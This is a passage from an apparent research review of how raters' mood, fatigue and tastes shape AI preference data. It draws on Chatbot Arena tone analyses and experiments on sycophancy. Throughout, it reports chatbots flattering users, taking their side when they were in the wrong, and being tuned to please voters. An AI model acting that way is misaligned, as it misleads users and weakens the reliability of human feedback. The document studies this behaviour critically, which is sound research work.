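The evidence for autopilot is suggestive at best. Runs occur even in a random sequence, and they get longer when one label is common. If the positive, negative and neutral labels in the final dataset came in random order, the average run would be about 1.6 labels. The late runs are only slightly longer than that, and a batch with an unusually large share of neutral tweets could produce them without any loss of attention. However, run length increased most clearly for two of the three students, in the batches where agreement was lowest.

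The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases. They also note that the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, which spread the work over more days. But nobody measured mood or energy, and the most synchronised batches were the early ones, when the students were also freshest. One would also expect a kappa as high as 0.98 on tweet sentiment if the students sometimes talked to each other, even though the software hid their labels.

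These habits would have different effects on preference data. A tired rater who keeps clicking the left-hand response adds noise if the developer has randomised the positions. If the same rater starts choosing the longer response without reading closely, the labels become biased towards length, even if the rater has no feelings about either response. Researchers who found that raters' preferences changed late in a session would have to rule out this kind of shortcut before attributing the change to mood. Fatigue doesn't always appear, though. Soleymani and colleagues found that workers did not become more bored as they watched more episodes.

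### The same worker two weeks later

Asking people to label the same items twice gives a rough idea of how much their passing state could matter. Hate speech is a good test because labelling it involves an emotional and moral reaction. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had people label hate speech on two occasions, in English and German. Labels were not less stable when the language changed, although the researchers had expected them to be because earlier research found that offensive phrases seem milder in a second language. Stability was low throughout, and on average people gave an item the same label both times in only 74.5% of cases.

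A later experiment makes it harder to attribute this to emotion. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers do four tasks and repeat them two weeks later. Of the 30 workers who started, 16 completed everything. The table shows how often they gave the same label both times.

| Task | Same label after two weeks |
|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 74.4% |
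| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 80.5% |

Labels for offensive language were slightly more stable than labels for whether one sentence follows from another. They should have been much less stable if passing feelings caused most of the changes. The researchers mention inattention as a possible cause, and together with uncertainty about hard items it could account for most of the inconsistency. A worker who had a settled view of every text but chose the wrong label by accident 15% of the time would repeat an offensive-or-not label about 74% of the time. The researchers chose items that earlier labellers had disagreed about, so labels for ordinary items would probably be more stable.

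Repeating a task can reveal the influence of background mood, because a rater's mood will often have changed by the second time. It is much worse at revealing feelings evoked by the answers themselves. A rater who is charmed by a friendly answer about baking today will probably be charmed by it again in two weeks, so their ratings will look consistent.

### Assigning a mood before a comparison

None of these studies put people in a particular mood and then asked them to choose between AI responses. *Emotions in annotation* (2023), a literature review, proposes an experiment on how emotion affects labelling but does not report results from one. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) tested a system that assigns items to workers based partly on their mood and fatigue. The system reduced labelling errors, but Mortágua simulated the workers. The result depends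 on assumptions, taken from earlier research, about how mood and fatigue affect performance, and it adds no evidence that those assumptions hold for real raters.

A direct test would assign moods to raters at random and give every group the same pairs of responses, including some in which one response is warmer and the other more accurate. Researchers would then compare how often each group chose the warmer response. If one group chose it 50% of the time and the other 53%, the experiment would need roughly 4,300 independent choices per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more in practice because choices by the same rater are not independent. Comparing a pleasant mood with a neutral one would avoid the ethical objection to making workers miserable, but it would not show the effects of a bad mood.

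## Emotional tone and votes in Chatbot Arena

The crowd workers in these studies labelled tweets, faces and star ratings. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, choose between AI responses, which is much closer to producing preference data. By mid-2026 the site had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. Nobody records how these voters feel, but researchers can compare their votes with the tone of the stored responses.

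A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request and gets answers from two unnamed chatbots. They pick one, declare a tie or say that both are bad, and only then learn the chatbots' names. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, calls these comparisons battles. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*, so brand loyalty should have little influence. Like developers of reward models, the site fits the Bradley-Terry model to preference data, but it scores each chatbot instead of each response.

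Unlike most paid raters, Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions and can prefer a response for any reason. Their votes can still be used to build reward models. Arena's *Product Changelog* records the July 2026 launch of AutoEvals, which ranks chatbots using reward models based on millions of users' preferences.

### Adjusting for style

People may vote for an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. To separate this from content, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

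P(left wins) = sigmoid(β(left) − β(right) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each β is a chatbot's strength. Each z is the difference between the two responses in one style feature, and γ is the weight voters appear to give that feature. A term like γz corresponds to k(w(A) − w(B)) in the baking example, where k was the extra weight a rater gave to warmth.

LMSYS compares the lengths of two responses by dividing the difference in their token counts by the sum (tokens are words or pieces of words). A response of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. LMSYS then normalises these values so that the weights of different features are comparable. Length had a weight of 0.249, and headers, lists and bold text each had 0.031 or less. Adjusting for length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

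### Adding tone

Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended this method to emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) and called the result sentiment control. They had Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five classes. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. They told the model to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject itself was happy or grim. They also counted emojis.

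Before any adjustment, cheerful responses won much more often than neutral ones. The table gives the percentage of battles in which the tone in each row beat the tone in each column.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
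| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Oddly, very negative responses also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to requests such as "roast me", where the user asks for an insulting answer.

They give no sample sizes, and some of the figures for very negative responses may be based on few battles. They report the win rate of positive over very negative responses as 0.597403, which is 46/77 to six decimal places, so there were probably 77 battles or a small multiple of that. The 54% figure, published as 0.539964, requires at least 563 battles. If there were only 563, the difference from 50% would fall just short of statistical significance.

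Chen and colleagues then estimated the weight of each feature while controlling for the strength of the chatbots. They ran the estimate once with every feature and once with only tone and emojis.

| Feature | All features | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
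| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

The classes rank in much the same order as in the raw win rates, but their weights are small. Emojis seem to have almost no effect once the regression includes tone.

### How small the adjusted effect is

At face value, a very positive response has an advantage of 0.0285 + 0.0258 = 0.0543 over a neutral one. If two chatbots were equally strong and their answers otherwise alike, the very positive answer would win with probability sigmoid(0.0543), or 51.4%. A raw win rate of 64% corresponds to 0.56 on the same scale, about ten times as much.

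That reading ignores the normalisation. LMSYS does not define the step exactly, but normalising usually means dividing by the standard deviation. Each weight would then describe a change of one standard deviation, not a switch from one tone to another. This matters because a response either belongs to a tone class or doesn't. Suppose 10% of responses are very positive, 40% are neutral, and the tones of the two responses in a battle are independent. The standard deviations of the differences are √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.42 for very positive and √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.69 for neutral. Dividing each weight by its standard deviation gives a total of about 0.10, or a win probability of 52.6%. Even if only 1% of responses were very positive, the win probability would be 56%.

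The units explain a little of the gap, and the adjustment explains most of it. The raw figures compare cheerful and neutral answers without accounting for which chatbots wrote them. Chen and colleagues observe that recent chatbots on the site seem more emotionally expressive than older ones. Recent chatbots also tend to be more capable, so a cheerful answer often wins because a better chatbot wrote it.

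The second set of weights shows roughly how much each part of the adjustment matters. With the same assumed shares of tones, adjusting only for emojis and for which chatbots were competing reduces the advantage of very positive over neutral from 64% to about 54%. Also adjusting for length and formatting reduces it to just under 53%. The strength of the chatbots appears to account for far more of the raw gap than the length of their answers does.

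### Llama 4 Maverick's experimental version

When Chen and colleagues adjusted for style, tone and emojis together, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. The two drops could be due to length rather than tone. Length is part of the style adjustment and has more than five times the weight of any tone class, so a wordy chatbot would have fallen even if voters were indifferent to its tone.

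For example, Meta submitted an experimental version of Maverick to Chatbot Arena that differed from the one it released to the public. LMArena, the company then running the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to change its policies.

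*Feedback Forensics* (2025), which describes a toolkit for measuring the personality of AI systems, compares the two versions. The Arena version was more enthusiastic (a strength of 0.95 on the toolkit's measure), friendlier (0.92), more likely to compliment the user's question (0.92) and more emotional (0.87). It was also more verbose (0.97) and used more bold and italic text (0.96). Any of these traits could have won votes, and because the Arena version had all of them at once, it is hard to tell from the battles which did.

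The experimental version is ninth in the unadjusted ranking that LMArena's *Arena-Rank* calculates from votes released in July 2025, so voters did not turn against it. This is suggestive evidence for the last step in the chain from feeling to behaviour, because a developer that set out to please human judges ended up with a gushing chatbot. However, the statement does not explain how Meta customised the model, so Meta may not have used a reward model.

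A developer can also exploit voters' tastes by choosing among versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies privately tested models on the site and published only selected scores. Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants before release. If Arena lists a score for a model that is available only on Arena's site, the company must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

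### Tone is not feeling

Even a perfect estimate of how tone affects votes would not show that voters' emotions affect their choices. Chen and colleagues measured the tone of the text with a classifier, which they do not report checking against human readers, and they did not ask voters how they felt. A voter might choose a cheerful answer because it lifted their mood, because they had asked for a birthday message, or because they took enthusiasm as a sign of effort. The last two reasons require little emotion, and the votes alone cannot distinguish them from the first.

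There is some evidence that voters judge effort by odd cues. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a rival to Chatbot Arena in which people compare responses during their ordinary conversations with chatbots. They preferred responses that took longer to load, even after Scale AI controlled for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that people may associate the wait with deeper thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could be responsible.

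Tone is also hard to separate from accuracy, as the sample conversations in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* show. In the "negative" one, the user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers who each have two sisters. The chatbot tells the user that there was no need to specify that Sally is a girl, then answers seven instead of one. In the "neutral" one, the chatbot tries and fails to write a sentence whose words grow from one letter to ten. A voter who rejected either response could have been reacting to the mistake.

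The "very negative" sample is a correction rather than a roast. The user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot correctly replies that this never happened and the question is nonsense. Some very negative answers may win because they are right and the competing answers accept a false premise.

The regression is no better at detecting background mood. If the site pairs chatbots at random, a voter's mood is not systematically related to which answer is more cheerful, so mood alone should not create the average advantage in the table. Mood could still make some voters care more about warmth than others do, but researchers would need some information about voters' moods to test this.

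### When adjusting for tone removes quality

Controlling for each chatbot's strength doesn't control for accuracy, because the same chatbot writes both good and bad answers. Suppose that tone has no effect on voters, but that chatbots tend to sound cheerful when they have done what the user asked and flat when they have not. Suppose also that each chatbot's cheerful answers are better than its flat ones by 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and that chatbot X succeeds, and so sounds cheerful, 80% of the time, and chatbot Y 20% of the time.

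X should beat Y in about 54% of battles because its answers are better. A regression that includes tone would give cheerfulness a weight of 0.3 (before normalisation), subtract its effect, and rate the two chatbots as equal. If voters had been choosing cheerful answers purely for their charm, the votes could have been the same, and the subtraction would have been correct. The two cases can't be distinguished using only the votes and tone labels.

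Refusals are a likely real example. A curt refusal may count as negative in tone, and it usually loses because it doesn't help. The regression would attribute part of that loss to negative tone and raise the scores of chatbots that refuse often to compensate. LMSYS raises a similar concern about length, since step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

Some adjustments, such as correcting for a response's position, are much safer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 Arena found that voters in one type of battle favoured the response on the left, and added a term for position to the regression. Being on the left doesn't make a response better, so as long as the site assigns sides at random, this correction can't remove differences in quality from the scores.

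Adjustment can also remove too little of the effect of tone, or hide it. If the classifier often mislabels tone, the estimated weights will usually be too small. Compliments and encouragement also make answers longer, so a regression that holds length constant may attribute to length some of the votes that were due to warmth. The effect of warmth on votes could therefore be larger than the figure of about 53% implies. Randomised experiments that change an answer's tone but not its content would give a better estimate.

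A reward model trained on these votes isn't given the chatbots' names, so it can't adjust for their strength as the regression does. When it can't identify the correct answer, cheerfulness will help it predict the winner even if cheerfulness didn't influence any votes. A chatbot trained to score well could then become more cheerful without becoming more accurate. The size of this effect depends on how well the reward model can recognise good answers by other means. Researchers can examine this directly by testing how the reward model scores positive words.

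### Whether the effect of tone has lasted

In the later data, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the weights for style stayed fairly stable between April and July 2025. But the style information in that release consists of counts of tokens and formatting, with no labels for tone.

The closest thing to a new test is Liu (2026), an independent analysis of the same release that used eleven text features to predict the winners of about 98,000 battles. One feature, a sycophancy score, had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.72). This is mild evidence against the idea that flattery wins votes on the site, but it doesn't replicate the tone analysis, because an answer can be cheerful without flattering anyone. A crude score could also easily miss flattery that a voter would notice.

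When Liu compared only chatbots with similar overall win rates, the weight of word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of the apparent appeal of long answers therefore seems to have come from stronger chatbots writing more. Differences in chatbot strength are also the most likely explanation for most of the raw advantage of cheerful answers.

Scale AI lists tone among the things that may influence users but adjusts only for length, formatting and loading time. It found that a response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other response, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. These figures are unadjusted, so they have the same weakness as the raw win rates for tone.

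Style may also matter differently in different tasks. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and it stopped adjusting the search rankings for style while it studied those effects. Chen and colleagues had said they would soon add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard, but Arena's changelog, which begins in July 2025, has no entry for sentiment control.

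In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with a direct check of factuality, meaning the share of a response's checkable claims that are true. Arena extracted more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and had AI search agents verify them. Chatbots that voters liked were only slightly more factual than the others, and most of the top ones lost points as factuality gained weight. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that the ranking addresses the same worry as style control, that people will choose an error-filled response because of its "formatting, length, tone, etc".

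The factuality labels would also allow a better test of tone. Researchers could take battles in which both responses were equally accurate and see whether the more cheerful one still won. They would have to control for usefulness separately, since an entirely accurate answer can still be unhelpful.

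## Experiments in which AI validation raises quality ratings

Researchers can learn more about why people prefer a response from experiments than from Chatbot Arena's votes, because in an experiment they can randomly assign people to a chatbot that takes the user's side. Most of these experiments concern personal advice, where a chatbot can easily offer validation, meaning that it tells users their feelings, views or actions are right or understandable. Validation becomes sycophancy when it makes a response less accurate or its advice worse, although many researchers call any chatbot sycophantic if it strongly tends to agree.

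### Personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two of them first appeared in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analyses for all three.

In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined being the person who described it. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged that the posters were in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with the posters. Participants read either GPT-4o's validating reply or a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to agree with the forum users. In another experiment, 801 people read the same disputes and replies, but some were told that a person had written the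 reply and others that an AI had.

In the remaining experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales, including one about the response's quality. The table shows how many points validation added or removed, with 95% confidence intervals.

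| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, adviser labelled human or AI | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
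| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Average quality ratings were about 9% higher with validation in the first and last columns, and about 15% higher in the middle one. Participants' trust in the adviser's competence and integrity was also 0.43 to 0.68 points higher with validation, on a scale from 0 to 7. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants who had received validation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

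Participants in these experiments did not compare two responses, so the results do not translate directly into preference labels. The confidence interval for the live chat implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which makes the effect about a third of a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who received validation would give the higher rating about 59% of the time. The effect is modest but roughly twice the pooled effect of mood on life satisfaction in the replications Lucas described.

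It is easier to judge whether the validating replies deserved their higher ratings in the imagined disputes, because there they contradicted the forum's verdict, the nearest thing to a correct answer. The real disputes had no verdict, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. The non-validating chatbot criticised every participant, so any who had behaved well had good reason to mark it down. The 0.46-point difference may therefore combine a preference for validation with lower ratings for unfair criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

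The experiment with 804 people also varied the tone of replies, but whether they sounded like a close friend or a machine made no significant difference to quality ratings. In this setting, people seem to have cared more about being told they were right than about how warmly they were told. The cheerful answers that won votes in Chatbot Arena may have done so partly because they agreed with users, which a measure of tone would miss.

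The adviser's label had a surprisingly large effect. People rated the quality of the same text 0.64 points higher (0.30 to 0.99) when they thought a person had written it. Quality ratings can evidently depend on things other than the response itself.

### Validation against a neutral alternative

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI that supported the user's views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Because GPT-4o tends to validate users even without being told to, the researchers used a second pass to remove validating language from the neutral AI's replies. Both AIs had the same instructions about tone and formatting.

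In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two AIs and rated the support they received. The sycophantic AI scored higher for emotional support (d = 0.54), for esteem support, such as recognising a person's strengths (d = 0.73), and for giving people confidence about what to do next (d = 0.39). It did not score significantly higher for informational support, which covers practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). Given the sample size, the true effect on informational support could be as large as about 0.27, which would still be smaller than the effect on quality in Cheng and colleagues' live chat.

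The difference has at least two possible explanations. Much of the earlier effect may have come from people's dislike of criticism, and the neutral AI did not criticize. Alternatively, people may count emotional support when asked about quality in general, but not when asked about information. Comfort may even be part of what makes advice about a painful quarrel good.

A longer experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues favours the second explanation. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had up to twelve conversations with it over three weeks. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where uncritical support could do harm. People found conversations with the sycophantic AI more helpful than those with the neutral AI. Bai and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to judge helpfulness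 too, and the word is broad enough to include feeling supported.

Only one of these experiments had people choose between AIs. Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 participants three-turn conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. The AIs were labeled only with letters and appeared in random order. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

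Those who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but were not significantly more or less likely than other participants to say their choice had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said it had given the most objective advice.

This is good evidence that how appealing a chatbot feels can influence a choice between chatbots, but participants were choosing which one to keep talking to. A person could reasonably want to talk more with the AI that made them feel understood while believing that another gave better advice. Raters asked to choose the better response are supposed to set that wish aside, and the experiment does not show how well they would do so.

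### The accuracy-approval gap

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with a measure of accuracy. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas, or sets of instructions. The objective persona was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona was told to offer support before gentle criticism, and the hard-sycophantic persona was told to agree even when the user was wrong. The baseline had no special instructions.

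On ordinary knowledge questions, all four personas were right 53% or 54% of the time. Their accuracy differed when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The table shows their accuracy under this pressure, along with ratings from 200 people who each discussed three policy proposals with one persona. The ratings use five-point scales and are given as points above the objective persona's rating.

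| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The most accurate persona was the least popular, and participants trusted it less than the baseline. But accuracy and approval were measured on different tasks. Raters discussed whether to adopt a four-day week, ban single-use plastics or strengthen content moderation. These questions have no agreed answer, so the ratings don't show anyone preferring an incorrect response to a correct one.

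Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed tone along with agreement. The objective persona may have been brusque, in which case a low rating for respect was accurate. They cannot tell whether people objected to the disagreement or to how the AI expressed it.

In a separate experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them using a persona's feedback. An AI grader's quality scores for the final emails did not differ significantly between personas, with adjusted averages within 0.05 points of one another on a scale from 0 to 5. The objective persona's greater accuracy under pressure therefore did not measurably improve the emails, though the task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit.

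More validation did not keep raising approval. Neither sycophantic persona did significantly better than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time in Naveed and Fain's tests. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports a similar pattern across responses ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings of trust and perceived competence rose with moderate validation and fell once the responses became sycophantic. If raters react the same way, obvious flattery should lose comparisons that milder validation would win.

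### Agreement in preference data

Researchers had looked for a similar preference in real training data before anyone ran these experiments. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how well each feature predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

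P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. Each α is the feature's apparent weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

All else being equal, each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. Many later papers cite this analysis as evidence that raters teach chatbots to flatter.

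An important weakness of the regression is that users are often right, so a response that agrees with them may win because it is correct. GPT-4's separate label for truthfulness might not capture all of that effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having an AI grader first decide whether the user's claim was valid and then score how much each response agreed with it. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes and Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries.

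| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between more and less | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

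The more agreeable response won 59% of non-tied comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, its advantage was large for valid factual claims and small for invalid moral ones, so some of the preference that Sharma and colleagues found was probably justified. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a general preference for flattery is weak.

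Chatbot Arena is the exception. Its largest gap in the table is for invalid claims about morals or relationships, the kind of case that Cheng and colleagues studied. But the gaps in the table are not adjusted for response length or for which chatbots wrote the responses, and adjustment could shrink them, as it did the advantage of cheerful answers.

A few strongly preferred corrections can lead a reward model to favour correction on average, even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that, when the Bradley-Terry model fits raters' choices exactly, whether the reward model favours agreement depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. Suppose that an agreeing response is compared equally often with each of ten corrections. It beats nine of them 60% of the time, but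 the tenth is unusually clear and beats it 99% of the time. The agreeing response wins 54% of all these comparisons, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average reward.

Raters' preferences may also explain less of chatbots' sycophancy than researchers assumed after 2023. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

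This does not entirely rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Example answers can come from chatbots already trained on preferences, which would introduce raters' tastes at an earlier stage. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, and noted that a reward model that strongly penalised it should have removed it.

### Feeling or evidence

None of these studies tested whether validation raises quality ratings by changing how raters feel. The questions Cheng and colleagues list cover trust, rightness, repair, quality and future use, but not how the reply made people feel. Sharma and colleagues had only the text and the crowdworkers' choices.

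Ibrahim and colleagues came closest in their three-week experiment, which examined what might mediate the sycophantic AI's effect on where people wanted to turn for personal advice. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic AI reduced people's preference for friends and family over the AI by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Feeling understood accounted statistically for 59% of this effect, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and positive feeling for 34%. The shares add up to more than 100% because these reactions overlap.

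The analysis makes an emotional explanation more plausible but does not test it for quality ratings, because it treats perceived helpfulness, the nearest equivalent of quality, as one of the proposed causes rather than the result. The estimate for positive feeling is also imprecise, at 0.13 points with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.26. The researchers randomly assigned only the AIs, not people's feelings, so people may have felt better because they found the conversation useful.

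Another possible explanation does not involve emotion. When an apparently neutral adviser agrees with people who think they are right, they may conclude that the adviser has good judgment. They may also take the agreement as further evidence that they are right. Either way, they would rate the response highly because they believed it was correct.

This can be rational. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they were in the right. If a friend would take their side 90% of the time when they were right and 30% of the time when they were wrong, the friend's agreement should raise their confidence to 75%. A chatbot's agreement is weaker evidence. In a separate test of 11 models, Cheng and colleagues found that the models sided with the user in 51% of cases where the Reddit forum had found the user at fault. If a chatbot with that error rate also took the user's side 90% of the time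 when the user was right, its agreement should raise the user's confidence only to 64%.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot either whether films are getting longer or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to agree either way, so its agreement is almost no evidence about film length, but someone who asks only one of the questions cannot see this. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a chatbot's repeated agreement can mislead even someone who updates their beliefs perfectly.

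*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* is the clearest attempt to separate the two accounts. In its experiments, people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, but became more extreme and certain in their views because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. They also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Validation and one-sided facts therefore seem to affect people differently, and a quality rating could reflect both.

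Cheng and colleagues found mixed results on objectivity. Validation changed people's beliefs about the conflict more when they saw the adviser as objective, as the rival account would predict. But they found no trait or perception that significantly altered validation's effect on quality ratings. Participants sometimes called their chatbot "objective" or "fair", but did so about as often when it was critical as when it was validating. If validation raised quality ratings mainly by making the chatbot seem impartial, one would expect participants to use these words more often for the validating chatbot.

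The choices in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment fit the emotional account better, because people who chose the sycophantic AI emphasised being understood rather than getting objective advice. But people do not always know why they prefer something, as the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment showed. A stronger test would tell some participants in advance that the chatbot takes every user's side. Its agreement would then not be evidence of anything, so any remaining increase in its quality ratings would need another explanation.

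A reward model would learn to favour agreement in either case, but the best way to improve the labels may differ. Giving raters time and tools to check facts should help if they mistake agreement for correctness, but it would help less if they already know a response is wrong and like it anyway.

### Users and paid raters

Participants in nearly all these experiments judged advice about their own lives, their own opinions or a dispute they imagined as their own. Many paid raters, however, judge responses to other people's requests. A response that excuses a user for missing a friend's wedding may relieve the user, but the rater has no guilt about the wedding to relieve.

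Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might reward agreement. An agreeing response may seem more supportive of the user, even to a rater who does not share the user's belief. The rater may also hold the same mistaken belief and prefer the response that confirms it. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the request also judges the responses. They therefore conjecture that reward models trained on these users' ratings will be more sycophantic than those trained on ratings from independent raters, but they do not test this.

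Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared Chatbot Arena, where real users voted, with HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the part of users. As the user's claim became more consequential, the gap in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. This is consistent with people wanting validation most when their own important decisions are at stake. But the two datasets also differ in their chatbots, topics and instructions to raters.

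Validation may raise quality ratings even when people only imagine themselves in the user's position. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it raised ratings at least as much for imagined disputes as for real ones, although the disputes and replies differed, so the effect sizes are not strictly comparable. If developers tell raters to judge each response as if they had written the request, the raters could adopt some of the user's bias along with the user's needs.

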